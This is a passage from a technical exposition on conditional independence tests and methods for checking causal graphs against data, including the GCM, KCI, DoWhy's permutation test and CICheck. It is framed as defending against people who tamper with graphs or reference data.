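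In both constructions, the data look dependent although they are conditionally independent. A practical test will reject independence, which is a false alarm. Neither construction helps an adversary hide a deleted arrow, since that requires making a real dependence look like independence.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every distribution at once, so tests can still be useful. If a defender has good reason to think that blood pressure does not depend on the eighth decimal of a hormone reading, a test can keep its level under the remaining distributions and still have high power. But the defender has to state that assumption and judge whether it holds for the data.

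### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters argue that analysts need tests whose assumptions they can judge, and propose one called the generalised covariance measure (GCM). It has four steps:

1. Predict X from Z with any regression method, and subtract the prediction from the actual value in each record. The difference is the residual.
2. Do the same for Y.
3. Multiply the two residuals in each record, and call the product R.
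4. Compute T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R) for n records. At the 5% level, reject the independence if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If X ⊥ Y | Z and the predictions are good, the products average about 0 and T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. With linear regressions, the GCM is close to a test of partial correlation, but it divides by the standard deviation of the products, which brings the false-alarm rate in the Z × N₁ example back to about 5%.

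The main requirement is that the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, the product should be well below 0.0001, so two errors well below 0.01 would be enough. The requirement applies to the product because prediction errors bias the mean of R only where both predictions are wrong at the same values of Z. Many regression methods can meet this requirement if X and Y vary smoothly with Z.

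Shah and Peters also show how the GCM fails when they do not. They generated X and Y as f(Z) plus independent noise, with

f(z) = e^(−z²/2) × sin(az)

A larger a makes the curve oscillate faster, which makes it harder to learn. For samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records, some value of a pushed the false-alarm rate above 5%. If the regressions miss a fast oscillation completely, it stays in both residuals and R averages about 0.29. The test then rejects a true independence in roughly 61% of samples with 100 records and in almost all samples with 1,000.

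### Dependences that average to zero

The GCM can also miss a dependence altogether. Let X and Z be independent standard normal variables and let Y = X² + noise, with noise of standard deviation 1. Y clearly depends on X, whatever Z is. The best prediction of X from Z is 0 and the best prediction of Y is 1, so

R = X × (X² − 1 + noise) = X³ − X + X × noise

Each of these terms has a mean of 0, because positive and negative values of X cancel. The test therefore rejects independence in about 5% of samples, just as it would if X and Y were independent. Neither perfect regressions nor a million records would raise that rate.

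Shah and Peters point out that the analyst can transform the variables before applying the test, provided the choice does not depend on the data. With X² in place of X, R has a mean of 2, and about 115 records give 80% power. But the defender has to think of squaring X, and each extra transformation adds a test to correct for.

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, describe a different blind spot, using an example where the residuals of X and Y have a correlation of sin(Z) and Z is standard normal. The correlation is positive for most positive values of Z and negative for most negative ones, and its average is exactly 0, so the GCM cannot detect this dependence. If the defender reversed the sign of R wherever Z is negative, 36 records would be enough for 80% power. Weighted versions of the GCM work this way, but the defender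 has to know, or learn from other data, where the correlation changes sign.

### Errors left over from the regressions

Popular tests often fail even on ordinary datasets, where no variable is hidden in the thirtieth decimal of another. He et al. investigated why by studying the kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI). This test compares many transformations of X and Y at once and gives more weight to pairs of records with similar values of Z. With suitable settings, it can in principle detect any dependence, and the GCM is nearly a special case of it.

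Testing whether X and Y are independent given Z is difficult because the analyst has to estimate how X and Y vary with Z. If the analyst knew the true averages of the transformed variables for every value of Z, a version of the kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI) would keep its false-positive rate within the chosen limit at every sample size, and would detect any given dependence with enough data. In practice, the analyst estimates these averages by regression, and the errors left in the two sets of residuals can look like a dependence. Learning the regressions on one half of the data and testing on the other does not remove the problem. If the regressions stay fixed while the number of test records grows, the test becomes increasingly likely to detect their errors.

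The power of the KCI depends on how close two records' values of Z must be for the test to compare them. If the range is too wide, positive and negative correlations cancel, as they do in the GCM. If it is too narrow, few records remain to compare. He and colleagues chose the range with the highest estimated power, which worked well when the dependence was real. But when the regressions were trained on only 200 records, some ranges produced far too many false alarms, and maximising power tended to select those ranges. With 1,000 training records, the false-alarm rate stayed under control at every range.

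Another experiment used several conditioning variables. When the same variable drove both the regressions and the dependence, the test raised false alarms in 21% of cases and missed no real dependence. When separate variables drove them, it raised false alarms in 10% and missed real dependence in 8%. A defender with few reference records may therefore do better to use most of them for the regressions and the rest for the test.

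### Swapping records with similar values

A defender can assume that X and Y vary slowly with Z instead of modelling how they vary. Records with nearly equal values of Z are then almost interchangeable, so the defender can sort the records into narrow bins by Z and shuffle X within each bin. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2022) shows how narrow the bins must be. If they are too wide, Z still varies within a bin and can make X and Y look dependent, and in the worst case the false-alarm rate comes close to 100%. Very narrow bins hold too few records to shuffle, which reduces the test's power.

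Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in a paper also called *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the bins depend on the observed values of Z. In the simplest version, the defender sorts 1,000 records by Z, pairs each with its neighbour, and counts the pairs that agree, meaning that the larger X goes with the larger Y. Under conditional independence, about 250 of the 500 pairs should agree, and at the 5% level the test rejects if the count differs from 250 by 23 or more. They show that using pairs loses at most a constant factor in power compared with the best possible test, if the distributions vary smoothly with Z. The test can still have no power if the defender chooses the wrong thing to count. For example, counting agreements misses Y = X² + noise, just as the GCM does.

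They also bound how far the false-alarm rate can exceed the level. For pairs, the excess is at most

4 × the sum over all pairs of (change in the distribution of X) × (change in the distribution of Y)

where each change is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two values of Z in the pair. Because the bound multiplies the changes, it is enough for one of the two distributions to vary slowly.

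Suppose Z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each distribution changes by at most 1 per unit of Z. With 1,000 records, the bound adds about 0.4 percentage points to the level. If the distributions can change ten times as fast, it adds about 40 points, which is too much to be useful. The defender then needs 10,000 records to reduce that to 4 points. The data alone cannot establish how fast the distributions change, because they could change between neighbouring records.

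### Discrete data and sparse groups

The theorem does not apply if Z takes only a few values, even if X and Y are continuous. The defender can then shuffle X among records with exactly the same Z. For example, to test whether dose and blood pressure are independent given sex, the defender shuffles the doses separately among men and among women. Sutherland proves that for discrete Z there are tests that keep the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level at every sample size and detect any dependence given enough data.

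That guarantee needs repeated values of Z, which become rare when there are many conditioning variables. If the 1,024 groups formed by ten yes-or-no variables are equally likely, 100 records contain only about five pairs that share a group. Five separate pairs allow only 32 shuffles, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/32, or about 3%, however strong the dependence.

Kim and colleagues show that with enough groups the original difficulty returns in full. If a test keeps its level α under every conditionally independent distribution with discrete Z, its power against any dependence is at most

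αρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J

for any whole number J of at least n(n − 1), where ρ is the probability that J random draws of Z are all different. Take 100 records and 46 yes-or-no conditioning variables, with every combination equally likely. For J = 990,000, ρ is about 0.993, and a test at the 5% level has a power of at most about 7%. In general, valid tests become powerless when the number of equally likely groups grows much faster than n⁴.

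Computers store every number to a limited number of digits, so all recorded data are discrete, but this doesn't help the defender if the stored values hardly ever repeat. Rounding Z more coarsely produces repeats but changes the hypothesis being tested, because X and Y can be independent given the exact Z and dependent given the rounded one.

### Guarantees that hold for one distribution at a time

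Most practical tests offer only a pointwise guarantee, which is weaker than the theorem requires. Under a pointwise guarantee, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to the test's level or below for each conditionally independent distribution, but the number of records this takes can differ between distributions.

For some problems a pointwise guarantee is enough. The t-test checks whether an average is 0. No fixed sample size keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every distribution with finite variance. But for each such distribution, the rate approaches 5% as the sample grows, and the test eventually detects any average other than 0. Two earlier papers claimed that their tests of conditional independence had the same properties, but both proofs contained errors.

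Sutherland proves that for continuous data, any independence test with a pointwise guarantee at the 5% level will detect some dependence in less than 6% of samples once the samples are large enough. The 6% can be replaced by any figure above 5%, and the result holds even if the dependent distributions must have perfectly smooth densities.

A pointwise guarantee still allows more than the original theorem does. Sutherland constructs a test that estimates the strength of dependence on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares it with a threshold δ. It rejects with probability

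α + (1 − α) × min(1, estimate/δ)

At the 5% level, the test rejects conditional independence in about 52.5% of large samples when the dependence is half as strong as the threshold, and in nearly all of them when it is at or above the threshold. Steadily lowering the threshold as records accumulate would eventually allow the test to detect every dependence. But then, for some conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate would keep returning to nearly 100%, however large the samples become.

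A pointwise guarantee holds only eventually, as the sample grows, so a defender with 1,000 reference records cannot tell from it whether 1,000 is enough. To work out how many records are needed, the defender again has to assume something about the data, such as how quickly the distributions change with Z.

### Choosing data that break the assumptions

An adversary who knows which test the defender uses may not need to alter the data. Suppose a nutrient causes harm when patients get too little or too much, and the graph contains an arrow from the nutrient to the harm. If the two effects balance as they do in Y = X² + noise, the adversary can delete the arrow and the altered graph will usually pass a GCM check. Anyone who trusts that graph will expect an overdose to cause no harm.

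An adversary with write access to the reference data can create a new blind spot. In the drug example, salt intake raises blood pressure. The adversary can pick half the patients at random and reflect their salt values about the mean, so that a value two units above it becomes two units below. The covariance between salt and blood pressure then falls to about 0, so the GCM does not detect that the arrow between them was deleted. The histogram of the salt column barely changes because the values were already symmetric, and half the entries remain genuine. A test that also compared the squares of the two variables could find the remaining dependence.

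Other adversaries may want a correct graph to fail validation. They can add the same rapidly oscillating function of Z to both X and Y. X and Y remain conditionally independent given Z, but the regressions fail to fit the oscillation. The defender may then discard a good graph or start to ignore alarms. If the PC algorithm learns a graph from these records, it keeps an extra edge between X and Y, which can also help hide another change.

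An attacker can target the conditioning variable even more easily. For example, replacing age in years with date of birth leaves hardly any two patients in the same group, so a test that shuffles within groups loses nearly all its power, even though the change looks like an improvement in the data.

Running several tests with different blind spots makes these attacks harder, but each test then needs a stricter threshold. The defender can also keep the choice of transformations secret, as long as that choice does not depend on the reference data.

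The defender has stronger protection when they know exactly how X was generated given Z, for instance because a lottery assigned the doses. They can simulate the lottery many times and check whether the real doses are more strongly related to the other variable in the test than the simulated doses. This keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size and any distribution of the other variables. In the drug example, the method can test whether dose and salt intake are unrelated, but not whether dose and blood pressure are unrelated given the hormone. The hormone responds to the dose, so the lottery does not determine how doses are distributed among patients with the same hormone level.

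## Comparing a graph with random relabellings

If twenty tests err independently at the 5% level, a sound graph fails at least one of them about 64% of the time. The defender can reduce these false alarms to 1.6% of samples by rejecting a graph only when it fails four or more tests, but this also makes tampering harder to detect. Suppose an edit makes one of the twenty independences false and the test for it always fails. The graph is then rejected only if at least three of the other nineteen tests fail by chance, so the edit goes undetected in about 93% of samples. An edit that makes two independences false still goes undetected in 77%.

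The 1.6% also assumes that each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which no test can guarantee for all continuous data. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) applied the KCI to simulated data from known graphs. In some settings it rejected up to 20% of the true graph's independences, even after a correction for multiple testing. At that rate, twenty true independences produce four or more failures 59% of the time. Eulig and colleagues therefore compare a graph's failures with those of random graphs of the same shape on the same data, instead of using a fixed limit.

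### How the permutation test works

1. For each variable, list its implied independences, given its direct causes, from all other variables that are not downstream of it.
2. Test all these independences and count the failures.
3. Shuffle the names of the variables and leave the arrows where they are. One shuffle of the drug graph X → M → Y ← Z, for example, is Z → X → M ← Y.
4. Count the failures of the shuffled graph on the same data.
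5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and compute the share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the original. Call this share the match rate.

The graph passes at the 5% level if its match rate is at most 5%. The match rate is a p-value, but a small one counts in the graph's favour because the null hypothesis is that the graph is no better than a random relabelling. Eleven variables have almost 40 million orders, so in practice the analyst samples them at random.

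A graph with more arrows implies fewer independences, so it has fewer chances to fail, and a test's false-alarm rate can change with the number of conditioning variables. Shuffling the names keeps the comparison fair because a shuffled graph implies the same number of independences as the original, with the same numbers of conditioning variables. If the tests raise too many false alarms, they do so for the shuffled graphs as well.

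Eulig and colleagues prove that a randomly relabelled graph passes at the 5% level at most 5% of the time. Their proof uses only the graphs' ranking by number of failures, so it holds however inaccurate the independence tests are, and the hardness theorem does not affect it. But the proof covers only randomly relabelled graphs, so it does not limit how often the test rejects a true graph or passes an altered one.

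### Graphs that the test cannot refute

Some graphs can't beat all of their random relabellings, whatever the data. The chain a → b → c has six relabellings, and two of them, a → b → c and c → b → a, are equivalent, so even with perfect tests a true chain has a match rate of at least 2 in 6, or 33%.

To recognise such cases, Eulig and colleagues also compute the share of relabellings that are equivalent to the original graph, called the equivalence rate here. This requires no data. If the rate is above 5%, too many relabellings imply the same independences, and the test gives no verdict. The rate is 100% for a graph that joins every pair of variables, so it reveals an adversary's attempt to hide an edit by adding every possible arrow.

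If the equivalence rate is low and the match rate is high, the test rejects the graph. If both rates are low, Eulig and colleagues regard the graph as corroborated but not verified, following the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a theory gains support only by surviving attempts to refute it.

The drug graph has only 24 relabellings, few enough to check by hand. The table assumes that the independence tests make no errors.

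| Graph | Failed tests | Match rate | Equivalence rate | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 5 | 1 in 24 (4%) | 1 in 24 (4%) | Pass |
| M → Y reversed | 3 of 5 | 12 in 24 (50%) | 1 in 24 (4%) | Reject |
| Z → Y deleted | 2 of 7 | 1 in 24 (4%) | 2 in 24 (8%) | No verdict |
| X → Y added | 0 of 4 | 2 in 24 (8%) | 2 in 24 (8%) | No verdict |

The test works fairly well as a tampering check on a graph this small. It clearly rejects the reversal, and the other two edits at least stop the graph from passing. But this graph has only three arrows, and a single arrow matters much less in a larger graph.

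### Experiments with mistaken users

Eulig and colleagues began with random graphs of 10, 20 or 30 variables, with one to three connections per variable on average. They generated 1,000 records for each graph, used 1,000 shuffles and averaged the match rates over 50 graphs of each kind. The true graphs had an average match rate below 0.5% in every setting.

They then simulated users who got part of the graph wrong. One kind knew all the arrows among some of the variables and placed the rest at random. When this user knew at most 60% of the variables, the average match rate was above the chosen level of 1% in every setting. Another kind deleted some arrows, added the same number of false ones and reversed others. Their average was above 1% in every setting once they made 1.5 edits per true arrow. In a graph with 30 arrows, that means 45 edits, which leave at most seven of the original arrows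 intact.

These results are averages, and Eulig and colleagues do not report what share of the wrong graphs the test rejected. A few graphs with high match rates can raise the average above the threshold while others still pass the test.

For real data, Eulig and colleagues used three graphs that experts had agreed on or that followed from the design of a system. The cloud data come from an application made up of many small services that call one another. If one service calls another, a delay in the second should slow down the first, so the researchers reversed the arrows of the call diagram to get a causal graph. They recorded delays for six days and averaged them over 20-minute intervals. The table gives the values they report for the three graphs.

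| Data | Variables | Arrows | Records | Failed tests | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling | 11 | 19 | 853 cells | 8% | 3.1% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 398 models | 50% | 3% |
| Cloud services | 39 | 40 | 432 intervals | 22% | 0% |

All three graphs pass at the 5% level, although a defender who expected only 5% of the tests to fail would have rejected them all. The car graph failed half its tests but still did better than 97% of its relabellings.

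The test was more sensitive to mistakes on these three datasets than on simulated data. The average match rate was above 5% on all three once the simulated user made edits equal to half the number of arrows in the graph, or knew at most 80% of the variables. For the cloud graph, half the number of arrows is still 20 edits.

A pass is weaker evidence for a learned graph than for an expert's, because independences that the algorithm used to build the graph can't count in its favour. Eulig and colleagues tried three algorithms that don't rely on independence tests alone, learning graphs from half of the records and checking them on the other half. On the protein data, the average match rate was 55% for the NOTEARS algorithm, 7% for CAM and 3.6% for LiNGAM. The LiNGAM graphs therefore passed on average, although turning one into the experts' graph would take about as many edits as that graph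 has arrows. On simulated data, NOTEARS graphs had an average match rate of only 1.4% despite 1.7 errors per true arrow, so a graph can evidently be much better than random and still be mostly wrong.

Eulig and colleagues concede that their baseline "may seem like a low bar", but point out that simulated experts and learning algorithms often fail to beat it. This is a good reason to use the test for catching honest mistakes, but it is less reassuring about an adversary, who starts from a graph that already passes and can make only the changes they need.

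### The test in DoWhy

The test is part of DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal analysis. PyWhy's *Graph refutations*, a page of the library's user guide, describes how to pass a graph and a dataset to the function falsify_graph. The function returns two yes-or-no values. "Falsifiable" means the equivalence rate is low enough for a verdict, and "falsified" means the test rejects the graph. The test is intended for users who have a graph, usually from an expert, and want to know whether the data contradict it before they rely on it.

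The check takes little computing time. In tests by Eulig and colleagues with 1,000 records and 100 shuffles, it took about 5 seconds for 10 variables and 56 minutes for 200. By default, the function draws only 20 shuffles at the 5% level. Eulig (2023) recommends 100 or 1,000 in the function's documentation for a more exact match rate.

Twenty shuffles can give unstable results. PyWhy's *Falsification of User-Given Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a worked demonstration, takes a true graph of five variables, adds a false arrow and removes a true one. The altered graph fails 2 of 11 tests. The software rejected it in one run, where 15% of the shuffled graphs did as well, but kept it in another run on the same data, where none did. Another verdict in the demonstration doesn't fit the 5% rule, because the software did not reject the true graph, which failed no test but had a match rate of 10%.

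An adversary could exploit this instability. Suppose 10% of all possible relabellings match an altered graph. With 20 shuffles, the graph meets the 5% rule in about 39% of runs, and an adversary who can run the check three times and submit the best result succeeds 77% of the time. With 1,000 shuffles, the graph would practically never pass. Sound graphs can also fail when there are too few shuffles. If the protein graph's true match rate is 3.1%, it fails the rule in about 13% of runs with 20 shuffles. A defender should therefore use at least 1,000 shuffles and not let the person who submits the graph choose the random seed.

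Tampering can also go undetected if a script checks only one of the test's two return values. Under the rule that Eulig and colleagues give, the test can reject a graph only if the graph is falsifiable. A graph that joins every pair of variables is not, so its "falsified" value is false, and a script that checks only that value will accept it.

The function can also suggest arrows to remove, by testing whether each arrow corresponds to a dependence. In the demonstration, it correctly identified the false arrow but did not report the missing one.

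### One altered arrow in a larger graph

In this invented example, ten machines run separately, and the load on each one raises its temperature. The true graph has 20 variables and ten arrows, one from each machine's load to its temperature. Suppose again that the independence tests make no errors.

An adversary deletes the arrow for one machine so that an operator will expect the machine to stay cool under a higher load. The altered graph now implies one false independence. A shuffled graph implies as few only if each of its nine arrows joins the load and temperature of the same machine. Only about one arrangement in 655 million does this, so the altered graph passes with a match rate of practically zero.

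The adversary can remove many more arrows without being detected. With eight of the ten gone, one arrangement in 323 matches the altered graph, so the graph still does better than 99.7% of them. The match rate rises above 5%, to 1 in 19, only when a single arrow remains. The equivalence rate stays below 1% throughout, so it doesn't reveal the tampering either.

An adversary can also pass the test by swapping names, even though the test uses shuffled names as its standard of a bad graph. If the adversary exchanges the names of two temperature variables, the graph wrongly predicts that the load on one machine heats another. It still passes, because only about one random relabelling in 7 million does as well.

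Errors in the independence tests make little difference. If the defender tests each unjoined pair once at the 5% level, the true graph has about 9 failures on average, the graph with one deleted arrow about 10 and a shuffled graph about 18. Real graphs can leave even more room for tampering to go undetected. In PyWhy's demonstration, the experts' protein graph failed 21 of 49 tests and still did better than 99 of 100 shuffled graphs, so nobody would notice one more failure from the match rate.

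### Comparing a graph with its approved version

The defender can detect a single edit much more easily by comparing the graph with the version that the organisation approved. In the machine example, the approved graph implies 180 independences between pairs of variables, and the altered graph implies 181. On the same reference data, the 180 original tests give the same results for both graphs. The one new test checks whether load and temperature are independent in the machine affected by the edit, and it fails.

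With fresh data, the defender should look at which tests fail rather than how many. The number of failures typically varies by about three from sample to sample, so a rise from 9 to 10 is within normal variation. The defender can instead test the new independence alone, without correcting for the other 180 tests. If the correlation between load and temperature is 0.5, Fisher's Z test then needs about 29 records for 80% power, compared with about 70 under a Bonferroni correction for all 181 tests.

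If the defender still has a trustworthy copy of the approved graph, comparing the two files arrow by arrow is even simpler and requires no data. The tests become useful when someone openly submits a change as a correction. Comparing the files then shows only what changed, so the defender can test the new independences to see whether the data contradict the change. The permutation test would probably pass both versions. *Model Evaluation and Markov Checking*, from the manual for Tetrad, another causal analysis program, describes a tool that lists whether the data violate each implied independence. A defender could keep its output as the record for later comparisons.

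Comparing a graph with the approved version, like checking a signature, can't show that the approved version was right. The permutation test is more useful during approval, when there is no earlier version to compare with. It can detect a graph that has little to do with the data, for instance because someone scrambled the column names or substituted a graph from another system.

Neither method detects an edit that adds no false independence, such as an edge reversal that produces an equivalent graph. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) instead tests whether the graph can explain how an extreme event spread.

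An adversary who knows that the defender compares versions will also want to change the stored results. In the protein example, marking one more test as an old failure would lengthen the list from 21 to 22, which few people would question. The organisation should therefore sign the list of results together with the graph.

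## Checking test results against one another

The checks described so far compare test results with a graph. Independences also constrain one another, so some combinations of results cannot all be right, whatever the graph. A defender can look for these combinations without a trustworthy graph or an approved version.

### Rules that independences obey

*Improving the Reliability of Causal Discovery from Small Data Sets Using Argumentation* (Bromberg and Margaritis, 2009) lists eight rules. {Y, W} means Y and W together.

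| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X ⊥ Y implies Y ⊥ X | If Y reveals nothing about X, X reveals nothing about Y |
| Decomposition | X ⊥ {Y, W} implies X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ W | If a pair reveals nothing about X, neither does either member |
| Weak union | X ⊥ {Y, W} implies X ⊥ Y given W | Nor does one member once the other is known |
| Contraction | X ⊥ Y, and X ⊥ W given Y, imply X ⊥ {Y, W} | If Y reveals nothing about X, and W adds nothing to Y, the pair reveals nothing |
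| Intersection | X ⊥ Y given W, and X ⊥ W given Y, imply X ⊥ {Y, W} | If each adds nothing to the other, the pair reveals nothing |
| Composition | X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ W imply X ⊥ {Y, W} | If neither reveals anything alone, the pair reveals nothing |
| Weak transitivity | X ⊥ Y, and X ⊥ Y given U, imply X ⊥ U or U ⊥ Y | If knowing U makes no difference to the independence of X and Y, U is independent of one of them |
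| Chordality | X ⊥ Y given {U, W}, and U ⊥ W given {X, Y}, imply X ⊥ Y given U or X ⊥ Y given W | If each pair separates the other, U or W alone separates X and Y |

The first four rules hold in every distribution. Intersection also requires every combination of values to be possible. The last three hold if the distribution is faithful to some causal graph. Of these, composition fails for the two coins and the variable recording whether they match. Every rule except chordality still holds if all its statements are conditioned on the same additional variables.

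Suppose three tests give these results:

1. X ⊥ Y
2. X ⊥ W | Y
3. X and W are dependent.

The first two results imply X ⊥ {Y, W} by contraction, and this implies X ⊥ W by decomposition, which contradicts the third result. X ⊥ W also follows directly from the probabilities. The first result means that P(x | y) = P(x), and the second means that P(x | y, w) = P(x | y). So P(x | y, w) = P(x) for every y, and averaging over y gives P(x | w) = P(x).

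At least one of the three results is therefore wrong, but the rules don't show which, because any two of the results together contradict the third.

Small samples can produce this contradiction without any tampering. For example, in a sample of 200 records, X might have a correlation of 0.13 with Y and 0.15 with W, while Y and W have a correlation of 0.5. At the 5% level, Fisher's Z test detects correlations of about 0.14 or more, so it accepts X ⊥ Y but rejects X ⊥ W. The partial correlation of X and W given Y is about 0.10, so the test also accepts X ⊥ W | Y.

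### CICheck

*Enabling Runtime Verification of Causal Discovery Algorithms with Automated Conditional Independence Reasoning* (Ma, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents CICheck, a program that applies the eight rules while an algorithm such as PC is running. After each independence test, CICheck adds the result to the earlier ones and checks whether they can all be true under the rules. If they can't, it stops the run or alerts the user.

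The final step of this check uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. Solvers can be very slow, so CICheck tries quicker methods first. For example, it skips the check until a test has used a conditioning variable. Results from tests without conditioning variables never contradict one another, because any pattern of dependent and independent pairs is possible if each dependent pair has its own hidden common cause.

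Ma and colleagues tested CICheck on four known networks with 5 to 11 variables. They gave PC correct test answers but reversed between 1% and 10% of them at random. CICheck found a contradiction in 38 of 40 runs, including 25 within 15% of the total number of tests. In the two runs it missed, the wrong answers were to tests without conditioning variables, and PC still connected the right pairs of variables.

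A single wrong answer is harder to find. In another experiment on the 11-variable protein network, Ma and colleagues reversed one of 1,258 answers, and CICheck missed it in three of five runs. An adversary with a specific aim would want to change as few answers as possible, so these five runs are more relevant to tampering than the other 40.

CICheck can also reduce the number of tests. Before each one, it checks whether the earlier results already determine the answer, and runs the test only if they don't. Ma and colleagues designed this mode for private data, where every test reveals something about the people in the records. The table shows the number of tests PC needed when every answer was correct.

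| Network | Variables | Tests without CICheck | Tests with CICheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 5 | 56 | 22 |
| Cancer | 5 | 57 | 22 |
| Survey | 6 | 115 | 51 |
| Protein signalling | 11 | 1,258 | 818 |

With an ordinary statistical test on data from the same networks and three simulated ones, CICheck avoided 41% of tests on average without making the learned graphs less accurate. But the reasoning took seven hours for the protein network, and Ma and colleagues expect the method to work for only about a dozen variables.

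Skipping redundant tests makes tampering harder to detect. A contradiction can appear only when a test is run whose result earlier results already determine, and the saving mode skips those tests. If an adversary changes an early result, CICheck may deduce further false results from it without consulting the data. A defender who cares more about detecting tampering than about privacy should run the redundant tests. In *Don’t Test What You Can Deduce*, Kim and Lee (2026) built a method into PC that also deduces results before testing, so the same applies to it.

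### Choosing between conflicting results

CICheck can stop when it finds a contradiction, but someone still has to decide which test result to reject. Bromberg and Margaritis automate this choice with argumentation, a branch of logic for reasoning from inconsistent information. An argument consists of a conclusion and the smallest set of consistent results that supports it. In the example above, X ⊥ Y and the dependence of X and W support the conclusion that X and W are dependent given Y. The opposing argument is the test result X ⊥ W | Y.

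One argument defeats another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or one of the results supporting that conclusion. The method accepts an argument if nothing defeats it, or if accepted arguments defeat every argument against it. It rejects any argument that an accepted one defeats and leaves the rest undecided. Two arguments can defeat each other, so a preference function ranks them and the stronger one prevails. Bromberg and Margaritis report that the method made both the test results and the learned graphs more accurate on small datasets.

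Automatic correction is riskier when someone may have tampered with the results. If the method ranks results with very small p-values highest, an adversary who can forge p-values could make a false result outrank the true results that contradict it, and the method would then reverse the true ones. This correction would also remove the contradiction that might have alerted the defender. The defender should therefore log every conflict before the method resolves it.

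### Errors that occur together

Ma and colleagues reversed answers at random, but real errors tend to occur in groups because the tests share data. Mazaheri and colleagues study this dependence. In the chain A → B → C, with every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, let a and b be the strengths of the two arrows. The correlation between A and B is then a, and the correlation between A and C is ab. If the first arrow happens to look weak in a sample, both correlations shrink, and A may test as independent of both B and C. These two errors don't contradict each other, because they match a graph in which only B and C are joined.

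Sampling error can also make one dependence easier to detect and another harder. Suppose the strengths are 0.5 for A → B, 0.3 for A → C and −0.3 for B → C. The correlation between A and C is then 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and that between B and C is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.15. If the strength of A → C appears to be 0.4 in a sample, the first correlation rises to 0.25 and the second weakens to −0.10.

Mazaheri and colleagues measure this by moving a distribution to the nearest one in which a chosen independence holds, then recording how much closer this brings it to satisfying a second independence. The first example matters more for a defender. CICheck is likely to find fewer errors in real data than in the 40 runs above, because a single disturbance can change several results in ways that remain consistent with one another.

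### Comparing estimates of the same effect

There are often several valid sets of variables to adjust for when estimating an effect. If the graph is right and the relations are linear, all of these sets give the same estimate in a large sample. *A Robustness Test for Estimating Total Effects with Covariate Adjustment* (Su and Henckel, 2022) presents a test of whether the estimates differ by more than chance allows. The test covers only mistakes relevant to the chosen effect, so a defender can apply it to the effect on which a decision depends.

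In the drug example, where the true graph is dose → hormone → pressure ← salt, suppose an adversary reverses the arrow from hormone to pressure. Under the altered graph, pressure affects the hormone, and four adjustment sets are valid for estimating this effect. In the real data they give different answers:

| Adjusting for | Estimated effect of pressure on the hormone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
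| Dose | 0.33 |
| Salt | 0.48 |
| Dose and salt | 0.40 |

With enough records, the test detects the reversal if it compares all four. But the number of valid sets grows quickly with the number of variables, so Su and Henckel also offer a shorter version that compares the smallest valid sets with the largest. Here the shorter version would compare only the first and last rows and miss the reversal completely. Those two rows give the same estimate because the outer arrows, dose → hormone and salt → pressure, happen to have the same coefficient.

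Estimates can also agree and still be wrong. In an example from Su and Henckel, three adjustment sets that are valid under a mistaken graph all give an effect of 1.25 when the true effect is 1, and the problem shows up only with a fourth, larger set. Likewise, under the drug graph that omits the hidden common cause U, adjusting for salt gives the same overestimate of the effect of dose on pressure as adjusting for nothing.

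Adding arrows can hide a reversal from this check, as it does from the independence tests. In the five-arrow version of the drug graph, dose and salt both affect pressure and the hormone, so the only valid adjustment set for the effect of pressure on the hormone contains both, and the defender has no second estimate to compare. An edit that produces an equivalent graph also passes. Equivalent linear graphs allow the same correlations, so the adjustment sets that are valid under the altered graph give matching estimates in the real data too.

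Su and Henckel tested the method on graphs of 10 and 15 variables that algorithms had learned from simulated data. They counted how often it rejected a graph at the 5% level when the valid sets really gave different answers. With 400 records, comparing all sets caught 88% of these cases among graphs learned from 100 records, but only 42% among the more accurate graphs learned from 400. With 50 records, it caught 17% of the cases among the more accurate graphs. A graph with one altered arrow would probably resemble the more accurate group.

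They also applied the test to the experts' protein graph, using the same 853 cells as earlier studies. Two of 36 cause-effect pairs failed after a Bonferroni correction, namely the protein PKA's effects on the proteins Erk and Akt. The graph allows 419 adjustment sets for each of these pairs. However, for 30 of the 36 pairs, all the sets together amounted to an estimated one independent comparison, so a long list of valid sets can contain very little evidence.

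### Learning graphs from subsets of the variables

A defender can also run the learning algorithm on different subsets of the variables and check whether the resulting graphs are consistent with one another. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) calls an algorithm self-compatible on a dataset if a single causal model could account for all its outputs.

The birth control example shows how an algorithm can fail this check. When the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancel, the pill and thrombosis are independent. Given the pill, pregnancy and thrombosis, the PC algorithm therefore finds a collider:

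pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis

Now replace the pill with smoking, which also causes thrombosis but is unrelated to pregnancy. PC finds another collider:

pregnancy → thrombosis ← smoking

The arrow between pregnancy and thrombosis points in opposite directions in different graphs, so at least one of them is wrong. More records would not remove the conflict, because every test result is correct. CICheck would not find a contradiction, since hidden common causes between neighbouring variables could produce the same independences.

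Faller and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 10 measured variables and 1,000 records. They learned graphs with RCD, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, first from all 10 variables and then from 40 random subsets of five. They then scored how often these graphs disagreed about the effect of one variable on another. Disagreements were common even though the data met the algorithm's assumptions. But datasets with worse scores tended to have more mistakes in the 10-variable graph, with a partial correlation of 0.52 after allowing for the number of arrows. When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, the chosen setting was at least as good as the other for 72% of the datasets.

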